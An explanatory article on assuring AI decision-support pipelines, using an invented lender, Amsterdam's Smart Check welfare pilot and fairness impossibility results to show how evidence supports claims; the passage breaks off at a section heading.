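# Assurance for cognitive computing systems: how an organisation can show that an AI decision-support pipeline behaves as intended

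## What is a cognitive computing system, and what does it mean to assure one?

A cognitive computing system combines data from several sources, models trained on past cases, and written rules to give people advice or conclusions. Banks use such systems to advise on credit, hospitals to warn of illness, welfare offices to pick out claims for investigation, and government departments to review tenders. Researchers were writing about cognitive systems in the 2000s, the term became popular in the 2010s, and most people now call these systems AI. Assurance means using argument and evidence to give other people justified confidence that a stated claim about a system is true. These people may be a hospital's board, a regulator, or an applicant whom a bank turned down. Few of them can inspect the model, and they would not learn much from inspection alone.

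### Where the term came from

IBM did the most to spread the phrase "cognitive computing". Its question-answering computer Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and the company began building a business on the win. The subtitle of *Smart Machines* (Kelly and Hamm, 2013) includes the phrase, and in the preface Kelly, an IBM research executive, announced an "era of cognitive computing". Hamm (2015) reported in *The Rise of Cognitive Business* that Watson had grown from a single application on one laboratory machine into 28 cloud services, including visual recognition and "personality insights".

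IBM had a reason to prefer "cognitive" to "artificial intelligence". In *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing*, an article for the Computing Research Association, IBM Research complained that Hollywood had co-opted artificial intelligence and that the media had mischaracterised it. "Cognitive" had fewer unwanted associations. It also suited Watson, which IBM wanted to sell to professionals as a helper. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Your cognitive future* says that Watson enables a "partnership between people and computers".

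"Cognitive" has never had one settled meaning, even within IBM. *Cognitive Systems*, an IBM research report by Kreulen, quotes one IBM definition about approximating the function, size and low power of the human brain, and another about data-centric machines for statistical analysis. *What is cognitive technology?*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), uses the term more loosely, to cover everything from office automation that follows "if this, then that" instructions to machine learning. It leaves the question of whether any of this is thinking to philosophers. Sanchez (2022), in *Governance and Assurance Within an Augmented Intelligence System*, a patent for the Texas company Cognitive Scale, preferred "augmented intelligence". He conceded that it does not differ technically from AI, but saw it as placing more emphasis on helping human judgment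 than on replacing it.

### A lender's pipeline

An invented lender will serve as the running example. It offers unsecured personal loans of up to £15,000, and each application passes through six stages:

1. **Application data.** The applicant fills in a form, a credit reference agency supplies a file, and software sorts three months of bank transactions into wages, rent and so on.
2. **Risk score.** A model that learned from the lender's past loans estimates the chance that the applicant will default within 12 months, meaning fall three payments behind.
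3. **Cut-off.** Below 8% the pipeline recommends approval; at 8% or above it recommends refusal.
4. **Policy rules.** Some rules override the score. The lender makes no loan to anyone under 18, and none that would push total debt repayments above 40% of take-home pay.
5. **Screen.** A loan officer sees the recommendation, the score and the three main reasons for it.
6. **Loan officer.** The officer decides, and can overrule the recommendation.

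The decision-support pipeline is the whole chain, and the model is one link in it. The pipeline can fail even when the model works correctly. The transaction software may read a parent's monthly gift as wages. Someone may type the cut-off as 0.8 instead of 0.08, which would approve nearly everyone. The screen may show the previous applicant's reasons, or the officer may have stopped reading the reasons at all. A person wrongly refused a loan has the same grievance whichever part failed, so a claim about the model alone is of little use to them.

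### Assurance and the activities around it

Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, writes in *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021) that assurance "provides a compelling case for the trustworthiness of the system or the algorithm". People gather evidence, often from several parties, and arrange it in a logical argument, called an assurance case, so that a decision-maker can see how much confidence in the system is justified.

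Dstl also warns that assurance does not guarantee safety or anything else. The people who build the case must try to break the system as well as confirm that it works, and if they find no negative evidence, they probably have not looked hard enough. A lender's board should therefore be uneasy about a dossier in which every result favours the pipeline.

The amount of assurance needed depends on the likelihood of failure, its consequences, and exposure, which grows with the number of systems in use and the time they run. A pipeline that advises on 200 loans a year needs less assurance than the same pipeline advising on 200,000.

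Several neighbouring activities feed assurance, and people often confuse them with it. The table follows Dstl's definitions for testing, verification and validation.

| Activity | What people do | At the lender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Check one function against a pass-or-fail criterion | Enter an applicant aged 17 and see whether the pipeline refuses |
| Verification | Check the system against its written specification | Confirm that the software applies the 8% cut-off and every policy rule as specified |
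| Validation | Check that the system meets its users' need | Find out whether applicants who score 5% really default about one time in twenty, and whether officers decide better with the screen than without it |
| Monitoring | Measure the system while it is in use | Compare predicted with actual defaults each month, and count how often officers overrule the advice |
| Audit | Examine records and practice against set criteria | Draw 100 refusals and trace each one from the raw data to the letter |
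| Governance | Decide who answers for the system and whether it may run | The credit committee approves the launch, sets the cut-off, and can suspend the pipeline |
| Assurance | Argue from the evidence to a stated claim, for others to judge | Set out for the board and the regulator why they should believe that the pipeline does what the lender says it does |

Verification and validation are the two rows most easily confused. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the system is right for its intended use. If the credit committee chose a poor cut-off, the pipeline can apply it correctly and pass verification but still fail validation.

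Governance differs from the rest because it ends in a decision. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, put this in a formula: an organisation should take a decision D only if

Conf(D | E) > τ(D).

Here E is the available evidence, Conf(D | E) is a number between 0 and 1 for how well that evidence justifies the decision D, and τ(D) is a threshold that rises with the stakes. The lender's evidence might therefore be enough for a trial in one branch but not for a national launch of the same pipeline.

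Srivastava and Sah compare two imaginary hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and observe the same 94% accuracy. The first introduced the model at random across its patients, so it can compare results with earlier care. It also logs every case in which a clinician disagrees with the model, watches for drift (a change over time that can make a model worse), and keeps records that an outsider can check. The second let clinicians use the model where they found it helpful, and has only the accuracy figure. In Srivastava and Sah's account, only the first hospital can defend a decision to deploy the model.

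That seems right, and it shows monitoring, audit records and governance as separate but interdependent. But the formula is more a way of describing confidence than a method for calculating it. Srivastava and Sah call the confidence score a conceptual construct, leave its calculation to existing statistical techniques, and prescribe no thresholds. They also score confidence in decisions, whereas an assurance case supports claims, and the lender needs both. For example, the claim that the pipeline predicts default well may be true and well supported, but the committee may still decide that the system costs more than it saves.

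### "As intended" by whom, and for what?

None of these activities can start until somebody has written down what the system is for. According to Dstl, without requirements nobody can demonstrate confidence in a system's behaviour, because nobody knows what it was intended for. The lender's statement of intended use might read as follows.

> The pipeline advises trained loan officers on applications for unsecured personal loans of up to £15,000 from adults living in the UK who are borrowing for themselves. It estimates the chance of default within 12 months, and an officer makes every decision. It does not set interest rates, and staff do not use it for business lending or debt collection.

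Suppose that a self-employed plumber applies for £12,000 to buy a van, and the score badly understates the risk. Without the statement, people could argue at length over whether the pipeline had failed. With it, they can see that somebody used the pipeline for business lending, which it was not intended for, and the lender should ask why the form let the application through. Or suppose that borrowers on five-year loans pay reliably for a year and then default in large numbers. The pipeline behaved as the statement specified, but the lender had written down the wrong intention. Only validation against the lender's real need, which is to get its money back, would reveal that mistake.

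It is harder to specify what a learned model is intended to do. In conventional software, as Dstl describes it, engineers turn a clear statement of what the system should do into precise requirements that they can test one at a time. For AI, the requirements follow less directly from that statement, partly because the training data themselves express some of them. The lender's model learned from past loans to treat frequent changes of address as a warning sign, though nobody at the lender had written that as a requirement. Those loans went only to people whom earlier officers had approved, so the data also reflect a credit policy that the lender may since have dropped.

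The written rules are also incomplete. ICAEW points out that many business processes rely on unwritten steps and on the common sense of the people who carry them out, and a team that automates the process may never capture these. For example, an experienced officer knows to ask a teaching assistant on a term-time contract about her income in August, which a rule based on the last three months' wages does not cover.

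### What exactly does an assurance report cover?

ICAEW's *Risk and assurance in emerging technologies* (2020) brought the matter to accountants, who sell assurance for a living. Its guidance tells them to settle with the client, before any work begins, which object they are to assure. For the lender the candidates are:

- the design process, for instance how the team chose the 12-month horizon and who challenged the choice;
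- the controls around the pipeline, such as who may change the cut-off and who reviews the change;
- the accuracy and completeness of the training data;
- the appropriateness of the decisions the model makes;
- one particular decision, say a refusal that an applicant disputes.

A favourable opinion on one item in this list is weak evidence about the others. An organisation can have strong controls around a model that predicts badly, and a faulty pipeline will still get many individual refusals right. So when a vendor advertises that an independent firm has "assured" its product, a buyer needs to know which item the firm examined.

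The choice also determines the method. Auditors distinguish a test of detail, which examines individual results, from a test of control, which examines the procedures meant to keep results correct. ICAEW's example is a credit model that may be biased by gender. For a test of detail, the auditor resubmits applications with only the gender reversed and checks whether the decisions change. For a test of control, the auditor reviews documents showing how the team removed gender from the training data, along with proxies such as first names or a record of a changed surname. ICAEW warns that tests of detail alone may not be able to establish whether a system that has learned from data works correctly, and advises auditors to concentrate on controls for such systems.

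Neither test is strong by itself. If the lender's model has no gender field, reversing the gender on the form will change nothing, even if the model has learned to use part-time hours or a gap in employment as proxies for gender. The documents can show only that the team removed the proxies it thought of. An auditor would want at least one more check, a comparison of predicted and actual default rates for men and for women. This requires the lender to hold gender data that it keeps out of the model.

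Many models keep retraining on live data and can pick up false associations. An opinion given in March may therefore not describe the model in use in September, so ICAEW suggests a programme of occasional reviews rather than a single engagement. The lender shows most of the signs of high risk that ICAEW lists, which include a high volume of decisions, likely bias, heavy regulation and a high probability that mistakes will harm people.

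### Two early attempts

Engineers had tried to build a discipline of this kind before IBM popularised the word "cognitive". At Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, "surety" engineering means making sure that a product is safe, secure and reliable, and that people can use it as intended but not in other ways. Peercy, Shaneyfelt and colleagues (2008) proposed applying this practice to cognitive systems in *A Surety Engineering Framework to Reduce Cognitive Systems Risks*. They used the term more narrowly than it was used later, to mean technologies with a plausible model of human cognitive processes as an essential part, so the lender's risk score would probably not have qualified.

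Their framework has five parts, called models. The specification model records what the system must do in normal, abnormal and hostile conditions. The design model describes how the system is built. The evaluation model compares the evidence with the requirements and measures the gap. The risk model covers which threats could exploit a gap, how likely that is and how much harm would follow. The maturity model grades the system on four levels, from early research to certified use where failure would be grave.

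The useful part is the record that Peercy and colleagues wanted for every requirement. It contains the requirement, the acceptance criterion, the planned check, the actual evidence, the gap between criterion and evidence, and a judgment of the risk. The lender could fill one in today. For example, it might require predicted default rates to fall within one percentage point of actual rates. If the predictions for last year's loans were two points off, the gap is one point, and a named person has to say whether the lender can accept it.

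Two research projects at Sandia served as the main illustrations. One, already finished, had built a workstation with sensors to infer a user's mental state. The framework was useful here for separating what the team had achieved (all the sensors ran together) from what it had not (extensive validation of the measurements, or any definite conclusion about a user's state of mind).

The other project, still at the planning stage, was to recognise people by their irises from several metres away, including people who did not cooperate. Peercy and colleagues entered "None identified" for abnormal and hostile conditions, although their own design notes discuss subjects who look away or wear hats to avoid recognition. A good template evidently does not ensure a good analysis. They did not claim to have proved the framework's benefits, and recommended applying it to actual projects to see how far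 the expected benefits appeared.

Cognitive Scale took another route and made assurance a function of the software platform. The company filed its patent in February 2020 and received it in July 2022. In the main claim, a system takes in data from many sources, turns them into "cognitively processed insights", performs a "governance and assurance operation", and passes the insights to an application that people use. One of Sanchez's process diagrams lists what falls under that operation, including four items that a lender would recognise:

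- **Explainability and evidence:** the reasons that appear beside the score on the officer's screen.
- **Policy enforcement:** a block on any recommendation that breaks the 40% repayment rule.
- **Model and data lineage:** a record of which version of the model, trained on which loans, scored a given application.
- **Auditability:** logs from which an outsider can reconstruct a decision.

Much of this is what engineers now call a control layer, meaning software and procedures around a model that check, log, restrict or stop what it does. Building it into the platform helps because the records exist from the first day and nobody has to piece them together after a complaint. However, the word "ensuring" in the claim implies a guarantee of the system's performance, which these functions cannot provide. Dstl distinguishes this kind of guarantee from assurance.

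A patent describes a design but is not evidence that the design works. The examiner checks whether an invention is new, not obvious and described well enough for others to build, but does not test it on real data such as a year of loan applications. Even if the platform worked perfectly, it could show the lender exactly which model produced a score of 5% and why without establishing that 5% of borrowers with that score default.

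## Why is a good test result not enough?

A test shows how a system handled a chosen set of cases, but an organisation also needs to know how it will handle the cases that arrive once people rely on it. Suppose the lender runs 300 past applications through its pipeline, compares each recommendation with the one the specification requires, and finds no errors. That result gives the board evidence for a weaker claim than "the pipeline does not make errors", and it is possible to calculate how much weaker.

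### What 300 clean cases establish

Surgeons have the same problem when a new operation has gone well every time so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper written with surgeons in mind, recommends a rule that Hanley published in 1983. If an event has happened to none of n patients, its probability is at most 3/n, with 95% confidence. The lender had 300 cases without an error, so the test shows only that the error rate is below about 3/300, or 1%.

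The rule follows from the probability that a pipeline passes every test case. If the pipeline has an error rate of p and the n cases are independent, that probability is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For example, a pipeline that gets one application in a hundred wrong would still pass a 300-case test about one time in twenty.

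At an error rate of 1%, a lender with 200,000 applications a year would get 2,000 wrong recommendations. To lower the upper bound on the error rate to 0.1%, the lender would need 3,000 test cases without an error. A single error among the original 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The 3/n bound is also a cautious limit rather than a best guess. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that using such figures in later decisions can backfire. For example, a lender that budgets for 2,000 errors a year may buy a second check it does not need. Winkler and his co-authors prefer a Bayesian estimate, which starts from what people already know about the error rate and updates it with the test results. They would rather use real prior information than assume none, because the starting point strongly affects the estimate. After 300 cases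 without an error, two standard ways of expressing "we know nothing" give average error rates of 0.33% and 0.17%. Their approach seems right for the lender's own planning, but the 3/n bound is probably safer for claims made to outsiders, because the prior information often comes from the people who built the system.

Both calculations assume independent cases. If a tester made the 300 applications by varying 30 real ones ten times each, and the pipeline treats the variants of each one alike, the test effectively has 30 cases and the bound is about 10%. Similarly, if engineers find five errors, fix them and run the same 300 cases again, a clean result mostly confirms the repairs.

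Unrepresentative test cases are a bigger problem, and adding more cases of the same kind does not solve it. Suppose one in five live applicants is self-employed and the test set contains none of them. The 300 error-free cases limit the error rate among employees to 1%, but the rate among the self-employed could be anything. The overall error rate could then be as high as about 21%. Even if the test included 3,000 more employees and found no errors, the overall rate could still be as high as 20%.

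### Positive predictive value depends on the population

A test set can also mislead by containing too many true cases, meaning the cases that the system is looking for. Two figures usually describe how well a model separates true cases from others. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it does not flag. The person who receives a flag wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. This value also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are true cases.

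Here is one model, with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, applied to 1,000 cases from each of two populations.

| | Half the cases are positive | 7% of the cases are positive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True cases | 500 | 70 |
| Rightly flagged | 400 | 56 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 186 |
| Positive predictive value | 400 / 500 = 80% | 56 / 242 = 23% |

With base rate p, the general formula is

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

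The model is the same in both columns, and its accuracy is 80% in both. False alarms come from people who are not true cases, and the second population has 930 such people instead of 500. To bring the positive predictive value back to 80% there at the same sensitivity, the model would need a specificity of 98.5%. Accuracy is a poor guide at low base rates, since a model that flags nobody would be 93% accurate in the second population.

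Developers often train and test on data with many positive cases, because a model learns little from a handful. This is fine if they recalculate the model's predictive values for the population it will be used on. But that calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new population, and often they don't. This is one reason for hospitals to test a vendor's model again on their own patients.

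### One version, tested without its surroundings

A representative test still goes out of date once the lender retrains its model. Even if the model stays the same, the applicants may change, and only monitoring would detect that drift.

Many tests cover only the model. A data scientist gives it a clean table of past cases and scores the output, without testing the rest of the pipeline. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there is little evidence on how public-sector systems behave inside the organisations that run them. An earlier study of Germany's employment service used real administrative data but evaluated models that the service had not deployed. The 2026 audit instead followed five years of actual decisions through the whole recruitment process.

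Amsterdam's welfare department ran into nearly all of these problems with a system called Smart Check. The case is useful because the city was unusually careful and unusually open about the results.

### Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and can send it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. This can delay the payment. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's initial review. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those it did investigate, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports a forecast that the project would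 save €2.4 million a year.

The officials knew that a national algorithm for childcare benefits had contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, a scandal over which the Dutch government resigned in 2021. Amsterdam therefore chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs so that staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 features, such as previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The team left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. An application that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators as "investigation-worthy". One employee then checked the flag, a second investigated, and a third made the decision.

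The weak point was the training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, a journalism organisation that analysed the model with the city's cooperation, found that more than 50% of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of the welfare population. That is roughly the gap between the two columns in the table above. The 7% counts people whom caseworkers suspected, rightly or wrongly, so it is not a true base rate either. The data also had no outcomes for people who were never investigated, and the city admitted that its labels left room for subjective judgment.

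Amsterdam consulted widely before using the model. Its data protection officer, the city's Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. The council's feedback led the city to cut the number of variables and drop age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It wrote that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, the city's summary says that the council "provided valuable input". This is true, but the summary omits the council's call to end the experiment.

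The city then ran a pre-pilot. It applied the model to applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The first results, in May 2022, showed that the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team also ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

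### Four measures of fairness

"Wrongly flagged more often" can mean several things. Lighthouse Reports published figures for the original model on four measures. The model is fair by a given measure if its figure is the same for both groups.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical parity | All flags ÷ everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
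| False discovery rate | Wrong flags ÷ all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags ÷ everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags ÷ everyone who did not warrant investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

For every 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model flagged 346, and 137 of those flags were wrong. For every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it flagged 530, and 177 were wrong. Flags were therefore wrong more often for Dutch applicants (about 40%, against 33%), so the model treats them worse on the false discovery rate. On the other three measures, it treats non-Dutch applicants worse.

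The relative gap is widest in the false positive rate, and the published figures explain why. Dividing each group's false positive share by its false positive rate gives the share that did not warrant investigation, about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch. The base rates in these data, meaning the shares that did warrant investigation, were therefore about 47% and 60%. The non-Dutch group had more wrong flags among fewer people who did not warrant investigation, with 177 among about 403, compared with 137 among about 530 in the Dutch group.

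Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate as too concerned with efficiency. The choice is defensible, but it makes the model look fairer. On the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% worse off. But a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong faced a 70% higher risk of a needless investigation than a Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong, and would surely regard the 70% figure as the relevant one.

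Base rates of 47% and 60% are also far above any rate caseworkers saw in ordinary applications. If 7% of applications had warranted investigation and the model had kept the same error rates, about nine in ten of its flags would have been wrong in each group. Because the labels came from past investigators, some of the difference between 47% and 60% may reflect the investigators' bias.

### Reweighting

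The team knew that the project would end if it could not correct the bias, so it reweighted the training data. Among the investigation-worthy cases, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among the other cases. This makes the weighted share of investigation-worthy cases more similar in the two groups, so the model gains less from using any feature correlated with nationality.

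This worked on the measure the city had chosen. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city published a notice about the system, the *Researchworthiness* entry in its Algorithm Register. It wrote there that the model treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it picked out applications better than staff could. The live pilot was still to be completed, according to the same entry.

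The gap in the false discovery rate had grown substantially, and full-time parents, whom the original model already wrongly flagged more often than others, were now at a greater disadvantage. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unequal treatment of a subgroup such as migrant women. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a similar problem in hiring research by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the base rates matched. There appeared to be parity on the usual measures, but a gap of about 10% remained when they checked against data from an audit study.

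### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Lighthouse Reports gives a mathematical explanation for the growing gap in the false discovery rate. It argues that when base rates differ, reducing one kind of bias will always increase another. A theorem supports a weaker version of this claim.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved one version while studying COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had shown that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe, its developer, answered that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the data. The proof rests on an identity that holds within any group:

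FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

FPR is the false positive rate, p the base rate, and FNR the false negative rate, the share of true cases the model misses. PPV is one minus the false discovery rate. The identity can be derived from a group of 1,000 people, of whom 1,000p are true cases. The model catches a share 1 − FNR of these cases. For each case it catches, it also raises (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms, by the definition of PPV. Dividing the false alarms by the 1,000(1 − p) people who are not true cases gives the false positive rate.

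If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, every term on the right of the equation is equal except p/(1 − p), so the false positive rates must differ. A yes-or-no prediction therefore cannot have equal PPV, false positive rates and false negative rates in two groups with different base rates, provided that the model catches some true cases and raises some false alarms. A model with no false alarms can have all three equal, even if it misses many cases. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a COMPAS label with the same PPV for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

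Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express a probability. They ask for three things:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group who receive a score of 30%, 30% turn out to be true cases, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the positive class:** true cases have the same average score in both groups.
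- **Balance for the negative class:** people who are not true cases have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold at the same time only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction. The result does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it would also apply to caseworkers who wrote down probabilities by hand.

Statistical parity does not resolve the conflict. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), Barocas and colleagues have shown that it conflicts both with calibration and with equal error rates. There are trivial exceptions, such as a model that flags people at random, which has equal error rates and flags both groups equally often. The results also depend on a yes-or-no outcome. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives an example with a non-binary outcome in which an imperfect predictor satisfies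 both calibration and balance although the groups' averages differ. The theorem therefore might not apply to a model that predicted how many euros the city would overpay, though it does apply to one that predicts whether an application is investigation-worthy.

Under these theorems, certain gaps cannot all be zero, but narrowing one gap does not always widen another. The Amsterdam figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had cancelled 22.5% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants at random. The share of non-Dutch applicants with a flag would fall from 53% to 41%, and their false positive rate from 44% to 34%. Their false positive share would fall to 13.7%, the same as for Dutch applicants. Their false discovery rate would stay at 33%, because random cancellation removes right and wrong flags in proportion. Three gaps would shrink and the fourth would stay the same. No welfare office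 should do this, since it would openly decide by nationality and throw away correct flags.

Better methods exist. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) adjusted models' outputs to improve statistical parity, error rates and predictive parity at the same time, with little loss of performance. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed small differences in place of exact equality and counted the combinations of PPV and error rates that satisfy the identity. With a margin of 5 percentage points on each measure, many combinations remained feasible even when the base rates differed by almost 20 points.

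This offers Amsterdam only limited reassurance. Feasible combinations were most common when base rates were near 50% and became rarer towards 0% and 100%. Bell and colleagues found no selection of pupils that met all their conditions in one real dataset, where the exam outcome applied to 4% of girls and 11% of boys. They also made their selections with the outcomes already known. This shows that acceptable selections exist in many datasets, but a model has to find one before anyone has investigated.

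### The live pilot

Lighthouse Reports says the city ran every new application through the reweighted model from June to August 2023, though the city's notice gave the planned dates as April to July. The model scored applications from nearly 1,600 people, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The bias came back in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was hardly any better at finding applications that warranted investigation. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot.

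Lighthouse Reports thinks that the 0.56 threshold was too low for a population with far fewer cases worth investigating than the training data, and that raising it would have prevented the excess flags. This is the base-rate effect again, and somebody could have calculated it before the pilot. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. It may have something to do with the investigators, who decided which flags counted as wrong and whose colleagues had shown the same pattern before.

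Chance may also have played a part. Lighthouse Reports gives the 22% without a margin of error, and 1,600 applications is not many for comparing groups. If, for example, there were 800 men and 800 women, and 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women were wrongly flagged, the 95% confidence interval would run from women being 8% less likely to be wrongly flagged than men to 61% more likely, so chance could explain the gap. If the rates were 30% and 36.6%, the interval would run from 6% to 40% more likely, and chance would be a poor explanation.

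The pilot's design made the results harder to interpret. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left nothing to compare it with over the same months. But according to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. When the city reran its analysis for the journalists, it also could not recreate the original split between training and test data.

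### Did the tests fail, or did they work?

One reading is that the tests failed. Amsterdam did nearly everything that advice on responsible AI recommends. It used an explainable model, assessed the effects on human rights, hired consultants and tested for bias, and all of this led it to pilot a biased and ineffective system on real applicants. De Zwart goes furthest, concluding that the city had used every tool available and still gone ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". The Participation Council had reached much the same view more than a year before the pilot, without any statistics on the model's errors.

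The other reading is that the trials served their purpose. The pre-pilot exposed the original bias without harming anyone, and the pilot exposed the new one after three months and 1,600 applications. The city had not committed to a full launch and could stop. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had said from the start that the point was to see whether the system worked. He wanted another 12 months to refine it, but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate.

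The second reading better explains the decision to stop. When an organisation cannot tell whether its system discriminates, and people may be harmed while it finds out, stopping is reasonable even if part of the measured bias was noise. The first reading is right about what the city claimed beforehand. The bias test supported only the claim that the reweighted model had nearly equal false positive shares by nationality on one set of past applications, but the city told the public that the model was fairer and more effective than its staff. As of September 2025, the Algorithm Register still carried those claims in the present tense, although it listed the model as "Out of use".

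Stopping the pilot did not remove bias from the welfare office, because applications went back to caseworkers, whom the city's own check had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the halt "a bit like no decision" for that reason. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the project's final end to autumn 2024.

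The city did plan to examine its human process more closely. Groot Wassink described a pilot in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the council drafted in 2024. The pilot would add random checks to the usual ones, which begin from a suspicion, to find out whether bias plays a part. Random checks provide outcomes for people whom nobody suspected, which the 3,400 training cases lacked. But the city would need many of them. If the Participation Council's figure of 3% is right, 300 random checks would find about nine fraudulent applications, too few to compare groups.

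## How is the argument that a system behaves as intended put together?

Amsterdam's bias test supported a claim about one set of past applications, but the city published a much broader claim. An assurance case sets out each step from the evidence to the claim, so that others can find such gaps. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins trace the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Most of the theory dates from the 1990s, when researchers at the University of York and at Adelard, a British consultancy, built on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal logic.

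Assurance cases were new in requiring an argument as well as evidence. *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a NASA report, contrasts them with standards, which mostly specify only the evidence that developers must produce. A standard might require the lender to test its model on 10,000 past loans. In an assurance case, the lender must also explain why a good result on those loans justifies confidence in how the model will handle next year's applicants.

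### The lender's case, step by step

The author begins with the top claim, which has to be specific enough to be true or false. "The pipeline is trustworthy" is too vague. The lender might write:

> When trained loan officers use the pipeline as the statement of intended use specifies, its recommendations follow credit policy and are based on accurate estimates of default risk.

The context comes next and specifies what the terms in the claim refer to. Here it includes the statement of intended use, version 4 of the model, the 8% cut-off, and the policy rules in force on a given date. Because the context is limited to version 4, the case does not cover version 5.

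No single test could establish that a system behaves as intended, so the argument's author splits that claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to check against evidence. The author also records the assumptions on which the evidence for each sub-claim depends.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The data reaching the model describe the applicant correctly | Staff check 500 applications by hand against bank statements | The 500 are typical |
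| In every score band, predicted default rates are within one percentage point of actual rates | Results of past loans, band by band | Next year's economy resembles last year's |
| The software applies the cut-off and the policy rules as written | Tests of every rule, including cases on the boundary | The live settings match the tested ones |
| Officers decide better with the screen than without it | A trial in which officers decide similar applications both ways | Officers behave the same outside the trial |
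| The lender would notice within a month if any of this stopped being true | Monthly reports, and a rehearsal with deliberately corrupted data | Somebody reads the reports |

The argument is the rule that connects these five sub-claims to the top claim. It states that the pipeline works if the data, model, software and officers all function as they should, and the lender would notice if they stopped. A reader can accept all five sub-claims and still reject this rule. For example, brokers may learn which answers lower the score and coach their clients, and none of the sub-claims covers that.

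Each row also needs its own argument. Suppose 4,000 past borrowers had scores averaging 5%, and 212 of them, or 5.3%, defaulted. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.6% to 6.0%, which barely supports the claim of "within one percentage point". But the claim is about all applicants, and the 4,000 exclude anyone earlier officers refused.

To close this gap, the lender needs a side claim, a term from the Assurance 2.0 method. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes side claims as extra justification or assumptions that support an argument. Here the side claim would be that the predicted default rate is correct for applicants whom earlier officers would have refused. The lender could test this by approving a small random sample of such applicants and accepting the losses, or it could narrow the top claim to applicants who resemble past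 borrowers.

### Two notations

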